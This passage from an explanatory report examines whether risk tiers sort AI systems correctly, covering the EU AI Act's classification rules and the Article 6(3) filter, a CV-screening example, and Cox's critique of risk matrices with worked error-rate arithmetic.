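# Can risk tiers sort AI systems correctly? Evidence from risk-based inspection

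## What are risk tiers, and how does an AI system get one?

A risk tier is a category that determines how strictly a regulator, or a company following its own rules, treats something that could cause harm. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, uses tiers to ban some uses of AI, set many requirements for others and leave the rest almost unregulated. South Korea has a similar law, and the largest AI developers sort their own models into tiers before releasing them. Inspectors of factories, food businesses and waste sites have used the same method for decades, ranking premises by risk mainly because they cannot visit all of them equally often.

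### Hazard, risk, score and tier

A hazard is something that can cause harm, whatever the chance that it will. A tank of chlorine is a hazard even if it never leaks. Risk is the chance of a harm combined with its size, and Article 3(2) of the AI Act, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), defines it in much the same way. The Act does not lay down how to combine the two. The simplest way, which Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, call expected risk, is to multiply the probability of each possible harm by its severity and add up the results:

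Expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

Here E stands for each harmful event in turn, P(E) for its probability and s(E) for its severity. Suppose a chlorine store has a one-in-ten chance each year of a leak that injures 10 people, and a dam has a one-in-100,000 chance each year of a collapse that injures 100,000. Each has an expected risk of one injury a year. Hardly anyone would want the same rules for both, so regulators need to know more than the expected risk to decide how strict the rules should be.

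Regulators rarely know these probabilities, so they work with a risk score, a number computed from observable indicators. A food inspectorate might give a restaurant ten points for an earlier violation and five for a recent change of owner. It might then divide the scale into risk tiers, so that every restaurant above twenty points gets two visits a year. The score is at best an estimate of the risk, and the cutoffs are a policy choice. Lawmakers can also assign tiers without a score by listing the activities that belong in each, as the AI Act mostly does.

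### Why governments began to inspect by risk

Risk-based inspection means sending inspectors more often to the sites judged riskier. Its best-known official statement comes from Britain, where in 2004 the Chancellor of the Exchequer asked Philip Hampton, a businessman, to review how regulators inspect and enforce. The National Audit Office's *Regulatory quality* (2008) describes the result as an ambitious programme to cut the burdens of regulation on business. That motive matters when interpreting the evidence, because the review aimed to reduce inspections without losing protection and was not a response to a disaster that inspectors had missed.

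Hampton (2005), in *Reducing administrative burdens*, looked at 63 national regulators and 468 local authorities, which between them carried out more than 3 million inspections a year. Of the national regulators, 36 used some sort of risk assessment, and 25 rewarded good performers with fewer visits or lighter reporting. Elsewhere inspectors spent their time oddly. In 2002–03 trading standards officers, who police weights, measures and fair dealing, made over 72,000 inspections of low-risk premises, while 40 per cent of the high-risk premises got no visit at all. The Environment Agency had been inspecting one pet cemetery eight times a year. After it brought in a risk framework for waste sites, its inspections there fell by a third, from 125,000 to 84,000. (The fall shows a lighter burden. It is no evidence that the agency chose the right sites to leave alone.)

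One of Hampton's calculations illustrates the logic of risk-based inspection. Officers had checked 22 per cent of alcohol measures and found 2 per cent of those wrong, but they had checked only 10 per cent of traders' weights and found 6 per cent wrong. If they had checked 5 per cent of the measures and 20 per cent of the weights, they would have made a quarter of a million fewer inspections and focused more on the equipment that was more often wrong. Hampton concluded that there should be "no inspections without a reason". The government accepted all 35 of his recommendations in the 2005 Budget, according to *Hampton and the regulators*, an article from the human-resources information service Brightmine.

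Hampton was mostly concerned with using tiers to decide whom to inspect. He also recommended that less risky businesses should have to supply less data, which means using tiers to decide which duties apply. The AI Act uses tiers almost entirely in this second way, and mistakes are more serious there. If an inspectorate wrongly ranks a dirty kitchen as low risk, the kitchen must still follow the hygiene rules, and a complaint or a chance visit can expose the mistake. If a law puts a dangerous AI system in a low tier, the provider has no duty to test it or keep records about it, so an inspector who came later would have little to examine. The record of risk-based inspection is therefore good evidence of how well people can sort by risk, but weaker evidence of what happens when they sort badly.

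### The EU AI Act, step by step

The Act places most of its duties on the provider, the firm or body that develops an AI system (or has it developed) and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer, who uses the system for work, has fewer duties. To find a system's tier, one first checks whether the Act bans it, then works down through the lower tiers.

Article 5 prohibits certain practices. The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, lists nine, including social scoring, untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The ninth, added in 2026, covers AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. Some bans have exceptions. For example, an employer may use emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons.

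A system that is not banned may still be high-risk, and there are two routes into that tier. The first, in Article 6(1) of the AI Act, depends on older laws for products such as medical devices, lifts and toys. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, a system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by the laws in Annex I (or is itself such a product) and those laws require an outside body to assess the product before sale. AI in robot-assisted surgery is a standard example.

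In July 2026 the EU narrowed this route with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation added that a system used solely for user assistance, efficiency, convenience or similar purposes unrelated to safety is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. It also moved machinery out of the list of products to which the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly.

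The second route, in Article 6(2), runs through a list of uses in Annex III. The list covers eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment and the management of workers
- essential private and public services and benefits
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- the administration of justice and democratic processes

Within each of these areas, the Annex lists particular uses, such as scoring a person's creditworthiness or deciding who is admitted to a university. A system is high-risk by this route only if its use is on the list. The Commission can add a use only by a formal legal act, and only after finding that it poses a risk at least equal to that of the uses already listed.

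High-risk systems are legal, but their providers must run a risk management process, control the quality of training data, write technical documentation, design for human oversight, and reach suitable levels of accuracy and security.

Article 50 adds transparency duties. Providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, and must mark synthetic images, audio, video and text as artificial. Deployers must disclose deepfakes. The Commission's overview presents these duties as a "limited risk" level between high and minimal. Gasiola and colleagues don't count it as a separate level, following legal scholars who deny that it is one. They have a point, since the same system can have both Article 50 and high-risk duties.

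All other AI systems fall into a residual category. The Act encourages voluntary codes of conduct for these systems and imposes no requirements on the systems themselves, though their providers and deployers have a general duty, which the 2026 regulation softened, to support their staff's understanding of AI. The Commission writes that most AI systems pose limited or no risk. Systems fall into this category by default, so nobody has to examine them first.

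### Intended purpose

At nearly every step, the deciding fact is the system's intended purpose, meaning the use the provider states in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the fullest account of how this works. The Commission published it for consultation on 19 May 2026, after the 2 February deadline set by Article 6(5). Details taken from the draft may differ from the final version.

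Under the draft, Annex III covers a system if and only if its intended purpose includes a listed use. Adding a human who checks the output doesn't affect this step, because the system's purpose stays the same. The provider must settle the tier before putting the system on the market, so it also doesn't matter whether anyone is using it yet.

Systems that do similar work can therefore fall into different tiers because of small differences in purpose. A program that scores the creditworthiness of individuals is high-risk, but one that scores companies from their balance sheets is not. Police software built to assess evidence or suspects can fall under the law enforcement heading of Annex III. The European Commission gives the example of an accounting firm's AI system for detecting money laundering, which does not fall under that heading because the firm is meeting its own legal obligation and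 is not acting on behalf of the police.

The 2026 regulation applied the same principle to the product route. According to its preamble, a component has a "safety function" when the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. But the legal definition keeps a second test, which is whether the component's failure would endanger people or property, whatever the provider intended.

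### The Article 6(3) filter

A provider whose system falls under Annex III has one way out. Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. This filter does not exist for systems that became high-risk through product law. To use it, the system must meet at least one of four conditions, which the European Commission wants providers to read narrowly:

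- (a) The system performs a narrow procedural task. Sorting school applications by the year group applied for would qualify. Ranking the applications, or labelling documents "useful" and "less useful", would not, because that is already a judgement about the case.
- (b) The system improves the result of a human activity that is already complete. It may polish a text or flag contradictions in finished work. If it proposes a substantially different answer, it has gone beyond improving.
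- (c) The system detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review. The usual example is software that notices anomalies in a teacher's grading after the teacher has finished.
- (d) The system performs a preparatory task for an assessment. Finding the relevant legal provisions for a benefits officer counts as preparation. Recommending what to do with a particular claim does not.

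The conditions concern the system's role in a decision, not how often it errs or how much harm its errors cause.

Two further rules limit this exemption. First, an Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, whichever condition it meets. Profiling here means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something personal about someone, such as their performance at work, health or reliability. The Commission's draft describes a tool that looks for departures from a company's past hiring patterns and thereby evaluates the recruiters who conduct the interviews. The tool could qualify under condition (c), but it stays high-risk because it profiles the recruiters. A customs system that uses data about goods, routes and payments to assess shipments does not profile anyone.

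The other rule concerns systems made of several parts. If the parts together materially influence a decision about an individual, the provider must classify them as one system, even if one part alone could have used the filter. The Commission extends this rule to agents, which are AI systems that carry out a linked series of actions, when those actions together serve a high-risk purpose.

### Who decides, and who can overrule

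The provider decides whether its own system passes the filter, and no authority approves the decision in advance. Article 6(4) requires the provider to document the assessment before the system goes on the market, hand it over if a national authority asks, and register the system in an EU database.

The 2026 reform kept the registration duty but reduced what providers must enter. The European Union's amending regulation describes registration of exempted systems as crucial for market surveillance and public accountability, yet it no longer requires a short summary of the grounds for considering the system not high-risk or a list of the member states where it is available. The provider must still enter the intended purpose and name the condition it relies on. A researcher or journalist consulting the register will therefore be able to see that a firm has claimed condition (d), for example,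 but not the firm's reasons.

Authorities can correct the provider's classification afterwards. According to the European Commission's *Article 80* page, a market surveillance authority (the national body that polices products on sale) must evaluate an exempted system if it has sufficient reason to think the system is high-risk. If it finds that the system is high-risk, it orders the provider to comply within a set period. The provider is fined if it fails to comply in time, or if the authority establishes that it misclassified the system to get around the rules. A provider that made an honest mistake and corrected it in time would not be fined under this article.

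Article 80 is written for systems that went through the filter. If a system's stated purpose is outside Annex III, its provider has no assessment to document and nothing to register, so the authority has no database entry to start from. A later section covers what firms do with that freedom.

### One CV-screening tool

Suppose a software firm sells employers a program that compares each CV with the job description, scores the applicant from 0 to 100 and shows the recruiter a ranked list. The recruiter then chooses whom to interview.

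None of the Article 5 bans covers this program, though the ban on emotion recognition in workplaces would become relevant if the firm added a feature that read applicants' emotions from video interviews. The program is not part of a lift or a medical device, so the product route does not apply either. Annex III does apply, because recruitment is a listed use, and the Commission's overview gives CV-sorting software as its example of a high-risk tool in employment. At this step, it does not matter that the recruiter makes the final decision.

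The firm cannot use the filter, so the program is high-risk. The program scores and ranks applicants, which rules out condition (a). Conditions (b) and (c) both require a completed human assessment, and no human has assessed anyone yet. Condition (d) fails because the program evaluates each applicant. Even if the program met one of these conditions, the filter would not apply, because the program processes personal data to predict how well someone would do a job, which is profiling.

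Suppose the firm sells a simpler program that converts CVs to a standard format, files them by vacancy and marks exact duplicates. This closely resembles a visa-processing example that the European Commission accepts as a narrow procedural task. The firm could exempt the program, record its reasoning and register it. But if the firm sells the converter as the front end of the ranking program, the two count as one system and the exemption no longer applies.

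A third product is a general office assistant that summarises documents. Its provider never mentions recruitment, so the stated purpose is not on the list and the assistant is not high-risk when it goes on sale. An employer then pastes in 300 CVs and asks for the best ten. For the applicants, the assistant does much the same work as the ranking program did. If the employer changes the intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk, Article 25 of the Act can make the employer the provider, with all the duties that brings. In practice, this happens only if the employer recognises what it has done or somebody else notices.

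### When the rules apply

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Most were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed that date in the regulation signed on 8 July 2026.

| Part of the Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans in Article 5 | 2 February 2025 (the ninth ban: 2 December 2026) |
| Rules for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Transparency duties in Article 50 | 2 August 2026 (marking of output by generative systems already on sale: 2 December 2026) |
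| High-risk by listed use (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk by product law (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |

The main reason for the delay was missing technical standards. A provider that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the law, so firms had been waiting for these standards. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the two standards bodies responsible missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, one standard, on quality management, had appeared, and the others were still in development.

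Article 6 is in the postponed part of the Act, so no provider yet has to classify a system under it, and there are no enforcement results to show how often providers get the tier wrong. Evidence about the accuracy of AI tiers has to come from experiments, case studies, and fields that have been sorting by risk for longer.

A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the European Union's preamble, if one unit was lawfully sold before that date, later units of the same type and model are exempt too. If the firm in the example starts selling its ranking program in November 2027 and never redesigns it, the firm can keep selling the program without meeting the high-risk duties. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

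### Tiers for models, a Korean law and company rules

The Act sorts general-purpose models separately. These models, such as those behind ChatGPT or Gemini, can do so many things that a stated purpose describes them poorly. All their providers must document the model, publish a summary of the training content and have a copyright policy. Providers of models "with systemic risk", a higher tier, must also evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Under Article 51 of the European Union's original Act, a model is presumed to belong in the higher tier once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations. A tier boundary set by the amount of calculation used in training is called a compute threshold. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can place a model in the tier on other grounds. Whether training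 compute picks out the right models is disputed, and the report discusses this later.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, has a tier for "high-impact" AI that resembles Annex III. It covers systems that could significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights in listed fields, including health care, energy, transport, hiring and loan decisions. The act has no tier of banned uses. An operator must review in advance whether its system is high-impact. It may ask the science ministry to confirm its conclusion, an option the EU's filter lacks. Like the EU, South Korea has separate safety duties for models trained with very large amounts of compute.

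AI companies base their tiers on what a model can do. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, introduced AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in 2025, had two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", for abilities such as helping people to make biological weapons. The company tests the model, decides whether it has crossed a threshold, and applies the safeguards for that tier. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its third level to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model needed it, though it had not established that it did. As this report uses the terms, these tiers track hazard, meaning the model's capability, more than risk. The likelihood of misuse depends on who has access to the model and what they want, which capability tests do not measure.

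### Do the Act's tiers measure risk?

Nobody calculated the risk of CV screening or credit scoring before putting them on the list, although the Act is known as risk-based regulation and Article 3(2) defines risk as a quantity. Gasiola and colleagues found no specific method for calculating risk in the documents they examined, from the 2021 impact assessment to the guidelines. They argue that the tiers rest on an abstract assessment, in which legislators considered types of use, judged how much harm each could do, and wrote criteria to match. We can therefore infer from a high-risk classification that lawmakers thought a kind of use was dangerous, but not that a given system in that tier is more dangerous than a given system outside it.

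The probability of harm depends on whether one counts a single application or a year of them. Suppose the ranking program wrongly rejects one suitable applicant in every 1,000 and handles 200,000 applications a year. The probability of harm is 0.1 per cent for a single application, but over a year harm is nearly certain, with about 200 people affected. Both descriptions are correct, and a firm would naturally prefer the first. Severity is also hard to measure, because a lost job opportunity and a breach of privacy have no natural common unit. The Commission stated in the impact assessment that it could not express the impact on fundamental rights in money. Gasiola and colleagues think one can still rank harms by severity without giving them a monetary value, much as courts do when they weigh one right against another.

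They also find that some of the Act's bans apply however unlikely the harm is. A rule based on expected risk would not produce such bans, because a grave but improbable harm can have a low average. Under this approach, which they call "severity-first", the legislator sorts by how bad the harm would be and considers probability afterwards, if at all. It would put the dam in a higher tier than the chlorine store, even though their averages are equal.

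Abstract tiers have practical advantages too. A firm can look up its tier before it has any users, and it cannot lower the tier by commissioning a favorable risk estimate. Gasiola and colleagues warn about such estimates and call the problem "risk hacking". A provider that counts only observed harms has a reason to collect little data, since unrecorded harms get a probability of zero. They propose requiring estimates under several interpretations of probability.

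Gasiola and colleagues read the Article 6(3) filter as bringing concrete risk back into the classification, because the provider assesses whether its particular system poses a significant risk. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission instead treats the filter's four conditions as exhaustive and rules out any separate assessment of risk. A system that meets a condition may leave the tier even if some risks remain. If the final guidelines keep this reading, measured risk will not affect the tier of any individual Annex III system. Providers would then have less room to manipulate probabilities at the filter and more reason to describe the system's task carefully.

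The rules could still change. Under Article 6 the Commission may add a filter condition, and must delete one, when there is "concrete and reliable evidence" that the change is justified. Much of that evidence would have to concern systems that providers have exempted from the high-risk tier, but the Act requires monitoring after sale only for high-risk systems.

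## What counts as misclassifying a hazard?

An AI system can end up in the wrong tier for three reasons, each of which needs a different fix. A firm that sells a CV-ranking program can misread the law. It can also read the law correctly and still have a dangerous product in a low tier, either because the law bases its tiers on the wrong features or because customers have found a new use for the product since it went on sale.

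### Three kinds of error

An application error is a mistake in applying the tiering rule to a case. The firm makes one if it exempts its ranking program as a "preparatory task", because the program evaluates the applicants. People also err in the cautious direction. US federal agencies have to publish inventories of the AI they use, and according to Nextgov's *DHS inventory of AI systems for cybersecurity is ‘not accurate’* (2024), the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the Department of Homeland Security had listed a cybersecurity tool that was not AI. GAO found the opposite mistake at the IRS, the tax agency, where AI uses were missing from the inventory. Like a provider under the AI Act, these officials had to check a system against a definition, though an inventory does not assign risk tiers.

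A rule error occurs when people correctly apply a rule whose criteria do not track the hazard. Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, give an example from weather forecasting. Suppose a service issues a warning when any one of three categories of rain (moderate, severe or extreme) has at least a 10 per cent chance. If a forecast gives each category a 9 per cent chance, the service issues no warning. If another forecast gives moderate rain an 11 per cent chance and the other two none, the service issues one. But the chance of moderate rain or worse is 27 per cent in the first forecast and only 11 per cent in the second. The remedy is to redefine the categories as "moderate or worse", "severe or worse" and "extreme".

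The AI Act's filter could produce the same kind of error. Suppose the program that converts CVs to a standard format drops the second page of one CV in twenty. Its provider may still correctly exempt it as performing a narrow procedural task, because the filter's conditions concern a system's role in a decision, not how often it fails. At 200,000 CVs a year, the program would damage 10,000 applications. If only a tenth of those applicants lost an interview as a result, that would be 1,000 people, compared with 200 for the high-risk ranking program.

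A stale tier was right when the provider assigned it but became wrong as the system or its surroundings changed. Whether the general office assistant into which an employer pastes 300 CVs is an example depends on how its provider presented it. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission interprets "intended purpose" more strictly than the Act's definition alone might suggest. If a provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as intended, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. An exclusion in the terms of service doesn't help if the marketing contradicts it. On this reading, a provider that sells such an assistant as outside the list makes an application error on the first day. If the provider clearly rules out recruitment in all its materials, the low tier is right at first and goes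 stale when the employer repurposes the assistant. A tier can also go stale when only the surroundings change, as when people build houses below a dam that engineers rated while the valley was empty.

Better guidance mainly corrects application errors. The Commission's draft guidelines offer worked examples, and a provider in doubt can ask the AI Act service desk or a national authority. The guidelines can prevent honest mistakes even though they are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. They may also fill gaps in the Act's text. *Self-Service or Not?* (2026), a study of practitioners who classify systems under the Act, cites earlier work on biometric identification in which some uses did not clearly fit a single category.

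Guidance cannot correct a rule error, and clear guidance may even make the error more uniform, because every provider of a faulty converter who understands the filter will claim the exemption. The rule itself has to change, and the Act provides for a yearly review of the Annex III list. Guidance can help with stale tiers by alerting employers who repurpose a system, but somebody still has to look at the system again after it has gone on sale.

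A test of accuracy can compare a provider's classification with the legally correct one or with the harm the system actually does. If a provider mistakenly puts a dangerous system in the high-risk tier when the law doesn't list it as high-risk, the classification fails the first comparison but passes the second. If ten lawyers agree on a classification, they have probably applied the rule correctly, but their agreement is no evidence that the rule identifies dangerous systems.

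### Counting the errors

Suppose 1,000 AI systems are on the market, 20 of them are dangerous, and we somehow know which ones. A tiering rule sorts them as follows.

| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High tier | 12 | 98 | 110 |
| Low tier | 8 | 882 | 890 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The eight dangerous systems in the low tier are false negatives, and the 98 safe ones in the high tier are false positives. Three percentages describe the table:

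- Sensitivity is the share of dangerous systems that end up in the high tier, here 12 out of 20, or 60 per cent.
- Specificity is the share of safe systems that end up in the low tier, here 882 out of 980, or 90 per cent.
- The base rate is the share of all systems that are dangerous, here 20 out of 1,000, or 2 per cent.

The rule flags 110 systems, and only 12 of them, about 11 per cent, are dangerous. The share is low because there are 49 safe systems for every dangerous one. The rule classifies 90 per cent of the safe systems correctly, but the other 10 per cent amount to 98 false positives. If 100 of the 1,000 systems were dangerous, a rule with the same sensitivity and specificity would flag 150, and 60 of those, or 40 per cent, would be dangerous. A tiering rule that worked well in a field with many bad performers can therefore look wasteful in a field with few.

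Only eight of the 890 systems in the low tier are dangerous, which is 0.9 per cent, less than half the base rate. A regulator could truthfully announce that 99 per cent of low-tier systems are safe, even though those eight make up 40 per cent of all the dangerous systems. Overall accuracy is even less informative. This rule classifies 89.4 per cent of systems correctly, while a rule that put every system in the low tier would classify 98 per cent correctly without identifying any dangerous ones.

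Someone has to examine the low tier to fill in the table, because its false negatives would otherwise go undetected. Researchers have done this for hospitals by comparing risk scores with what inspectors later found. For AI systems, nobody yet has the data for any of the table's columns.

### When one system carries most of the loss

So far, each dangerous system has counted equally. Now suppose one of the 20 accounts for 90 per cent of the expected loss, and the other 19 share the remaining 10 per cent equally. The table still shows 12 caught and eight missed, but the share of expected loss caught depends mostly on whether that one system was among the 12 or the eight.

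Suppose one of 20 hazardous systems accounts for about nine-tenths of their total expected loss, and the other 19 share the rest equally. A rule that places 12 of the 20 in the high tier has a sensitivity of 60 per cent, whichever 12 they are. But the high tier covers about 96 per cent of the expected loss if the most hazardous system is among the 12, and only about 6 per cent if it is among the eight missed. A rule that missed only that system would have a sensitivity of 95 per cent and still leave about nine-tenths of the expected loss in the low tier.

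The obvious correction is to weight each system by its expected loss:

Loss-weighted sensitivity = expected loss of the dangerous systems in the high tier ÷ expected loss of all dangerous systems

This is the right quantity for a regulator who cares about total harm, but it is hard to estimate because the systems that contribute most to it are often those whose worst outcome has never happened. Random audits are of limited help. An inspector who examined 100 of the 890 low-tier systems would have about a 60 per cent chance of finding at least one of the eight false negatives, but only an 11 per cent chance of finding the one that accounts for most of the harm. An inspectorate could run such audits for years and report a low error rate each time, yet have no warning of a disaster.

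### Cox's results on risk matrices

Many organisations assign tiers with a risk matrix, a table with frequency ratings along one side, severity ratings along the other, and a priority level or colour in each cell. Military and national standards recommend these tables, and some AI developers include basic ones in their safety frameworks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Louis Anthony Cox (2008) examined their mathematical properties and found several faults that come from the format itself.

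One of these is poor resolution, which means that a typical matrix lets users correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Cox puts the fraction at less than 10 per cent in some cases, partly because very different risks receive the same rating. This matters most to someone who wants a ranked list. Ranking systems within a tier is less necessary under a law that attaches the same duties to all of them.

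Reversed rankings are more serious. For example, a matrix might have one cutoff at a probability of 0.1 and another at a loss of 100. Systems above both cutoffs go in the top tier, systems above one go in the middle, and the rest go in the bottom tier. A system with a probability of 0.09 and a loss of 1,000 just misses the probability cutoff and goes in the middle tier. Its expected loss is 0.09 × 1,000 = 90. A system with a probability of 0.11 and a loss of 110 goes in the top tier, but its expected loss is only 0.11 × 110 = 12.1, about a seventh of the middle-tier system's.

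*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) includes an example that Cox drew from a US military standard. A leak that spills one ounce of fuel five times an hour is rated "medium" because each spill is negligible. A leak that spills ten pounds once a week is rated "high", even though the first leak spills 52.5 pounds in a week.

Moving the cutoffs would fix these pairs but create others. On a graph of probability against loss, hazards with the same expected loss lie on a downward-sloping curve, while the cells of a matrix have horizontal and vertical edges. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post that works through the proofs, shows that a matrix will therefore misorder some hazards if a top-tier cell and a bottom-tier cell share an edge. The curve through the middle of that edge passes through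 both cells, so some hazards just above the curve in the bottom tier are riskier than some just below it in the top tier. To keep every top-tier risk above every bottom-tier one, a matrix needs a middle tier between them, whose expected losses will overlap with those of its neighbours.

Cox added two conditions. A hazard that grows steadily in both frequency and severity should pass through the middle tier before it reaches the top, and cells that cover similar levels of risk should share a tier as far as possible. With three rows, three columns and three tiers, only one pattern meets all the conditions. The cell with the highest frequency and severity is in the top tier, the whole lowest-frequency row and lowest-severity column are in the bottom tier, and the remaining three cells are in the middle.

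In that pattern, a hazard in the lowest-frequency row goes in the bottom tier however severe it is, because the conditions require the matrix to agree with expected loss. Anyone who wants rare catastrophes in a high tier has to give up that agreement and sort by severity first, as Gasiola and colleagues think the AI Act does.

### Worse than chance

Cox shows that risk tiers can rank hazards less accurately than a coin toss when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, so that worse outcomes are rarer. Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1 with cutoffs at 0.5, and frequency and severity always add up to 0.9. A hazard with 0.45 on both scales lands in the bottom tier with an expected loss of about 0.20, while one with a severity of 0.8 and a frequency of 0.1 lands in the middle tier with an expected loss of 0.08. Every hazard in the middle tier has a lower expected loss than every hazard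 in the bottom tier, so the tiers give the wrong order whenever two hazards fall in different tiers.

Frequency and severity are often negatively correlated. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, expect this wherever people have already worked to make the worst outcomes rare. They tested Cox's warning on 12 infections that patients can catch from donated blood, using Canadian figures from 1987 to 1996. The correlation, on logarithmic scales, was −0.81, so this was a case where the matrix could fail.

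The tiers mostly sorted the real data points correctly. The medium-tier risks were larger than the low-tier ones, although the low tier contained risks that differed by a factor of 1,000, which confirms the complaint about resolution. Vatanpour and colleagues got a reversal only after they added four invented data points, derived from a curve fitted to the real ones. Two of these fell in the medium tier with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, while a real virus in the low tier had a risk of 3 by direct calculation and 10 by the fitted curve. The study shows that a reversal can happen with realistic numbers, but gives no evidence that it happens often. Its severity figures were also the researchers' judgements, expressed in powers of ten, so even the "true" risks depended on opinion.

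Those opinions are a separate source of error. Cox pointed out that two users can give the same risk opposite ratings, because they have to decide what counts as severe. Krisper finds this problem in a safety standard for cars, which distinguishes situations that drivers meet "a few times a year" from those they meet "once a month or more often" and leaves open where six times a year belongs. The choice can save a lot of money, since moving a borderline component down from the strictest class can halve the development effort. Company frameworks for AI can be vaguer still. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one for setting its capability thresholds by a heightened risk of "severe harm" without defining the phrase or giving any probabilities.

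In *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, Cox (2009) raised a different objection, which holds even if every score is correct. Regulators often rank hazards and spend their budget from the top of the list downwards. Suppose the two highest-ranked AI systems run on the same underlying model, and nobody knows whether the available safeguard works on that model. A regulator that spends its whole budget on those two will reduce both risks or neither. It might do better to split the budget between one of them and an unrelated system further down the list. Cox recommends choosing the set of actions together, as an investor chooses a portfolio.

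The AI Act sorts systems by lists of uses, not by a matrix, so the proofs about rows and columns do not apply to it directly. But it is also coarse, because a single high-risk tier covers systems as different as exam graders and surgical robots. The Act offsets this a little by making providers meet the tier's requirements in a way that suits each system's purpose and risks.

### Why anyone keeps coarse tiers

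Krisper would replace risk matrices entirely with ranges, probability distributions and simulations. Vatanpour and colleagues confirmed the fault in principle but would keep the matrices. Much of this disagreement is about whether the data exist. An organisation with years of data on leaks gains little by converting pounds per week into "marginal" and "critical". For a new kind of AI system there may be no data, and a simulation would then only express guesses as precise numbers. Krisper accepts that quantitative methods do not solve the problem of risk factors that nobody thought to include.

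Coarse tiers are also easy to use. Britain's National Health Service wanted a matrix that was simple and gave consistent results when used by staff in different jobs, and a small firm classifying its own software has similar needs. Coarse tiers are predictable, and people can challenge them. A rejected job applicant can argue in court that a program ranks candidates and so belongs on the list. She would struggle to dispute an expected loss of 12.1 when the firm holds all the data behind it.

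The international standard on risk assessment, which Vatanpour and colleagues quote, describes risk matrices as easy and quick to use but very subjective, with significant variation between raters. This weakens the case that they classify hazards consistently. A list of uses is probably more consistent than a severity scale, because whether a program screens CVs is a more factual question than whether its harm is "moderate".

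Vatanpour and colleagues want the matrix to inform decisions without determining them. That is sensible advice for a hospital manager, who can still decide to act on a hazard in a yellow cell, but it is hard to apply to a law in which the tier automatically determines the duties. They also describe a compromise from Alberta, where the drinking-water authorities give frequency and severity numerical scores and multiply them to set the tier. With a boundary at an expected loss of 10, both systems in the worked example would be in the top tier. This removes the reversal, but the result still depends on how well somebody chose the scores.

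### Where to put the boundary

No boundary can eliminate both kinds of error unless the rule separates dangerous from safe systems perfectly. Lowering the boundary catches more dangerous systems but also burdens more safe ones. The best place to set it depends on how much worse one error is than the other.

Let p be the probability that a system is dangerous, given what the regulator knows. Putting it in the low tier has an average cost of p times the cost of a miss. Putting it in the high tier has an average cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. The two are equal when

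p = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

and any system above that value belongs in the high tier. Taggart and Wilke illustrate the formula with an imaginary town on a river. At three metres the water covers a low road, and residents think a missed warning is about as bad as a false one, so the town should warn when the probability reaches 50 per cent. At four metres the school has to close, a miss is three times as bad, and the threshold falls to 25 per cent. At six metres a third of the town is cut off, a miss is four times as bad, and the threshold is 20 per cent.

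The same reasoning applies to the rule for the 1,000 AI systems. Compared with leaving every system in the low tier, the rule prevents 12 misses but adds 98 false alarms, so it is better if a miss is more than about eight times as bad as a false alarm. Compared with putting every system in the high tier, it avoids 882 false alarms but allows eight misses, so it is better if a miss is less than about 110 times as bad. Outside that range, the regulator would do better to treat all the systems alike.

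A single ratio is too crude if one system accounts for most of the loss. Where a miss would be 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is about 0.1 per cent, so even slim evidence of danger justifies the high tier. Taggart and Wilke make a similar adjustment when they score forecasters. In their town, errors at the boundary between the two highest warnings count ten times as much as errors at the lowest boundary, because they lead to a needless evacuation or a stranded community.

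The harm counted for a miss should be only what the high tier's duties would have prevented. If documentation and human oversight would have stopped half the harm, only that half counts, and the threshold should be higher. Gasiola and colleagues account for this by proposing to weigh the reduction in risk against the system's benefits and the costs to providers, deployers and regulators. How much a miss should count relative to a false alarm is also partly a political choice, since the provider pays for most false alarms and other people suffer most of the misses. Taggart and Wilke's imaginary town made that choice by asking its residents.

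## Do inspectors' risk scores find the worst performers?

Regulators seldom inspect every site with a low risk score, because the score is meant to save them those visits. The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates health and social care in England, was an exception. It committed to inspecting every National Health Service (NHS) hospital trust by July 2016, whatever its score. (A trust is a public body that runs one or more hospitals.) Researchers could therefore count false negatives as well as false positives.

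### The hospital score

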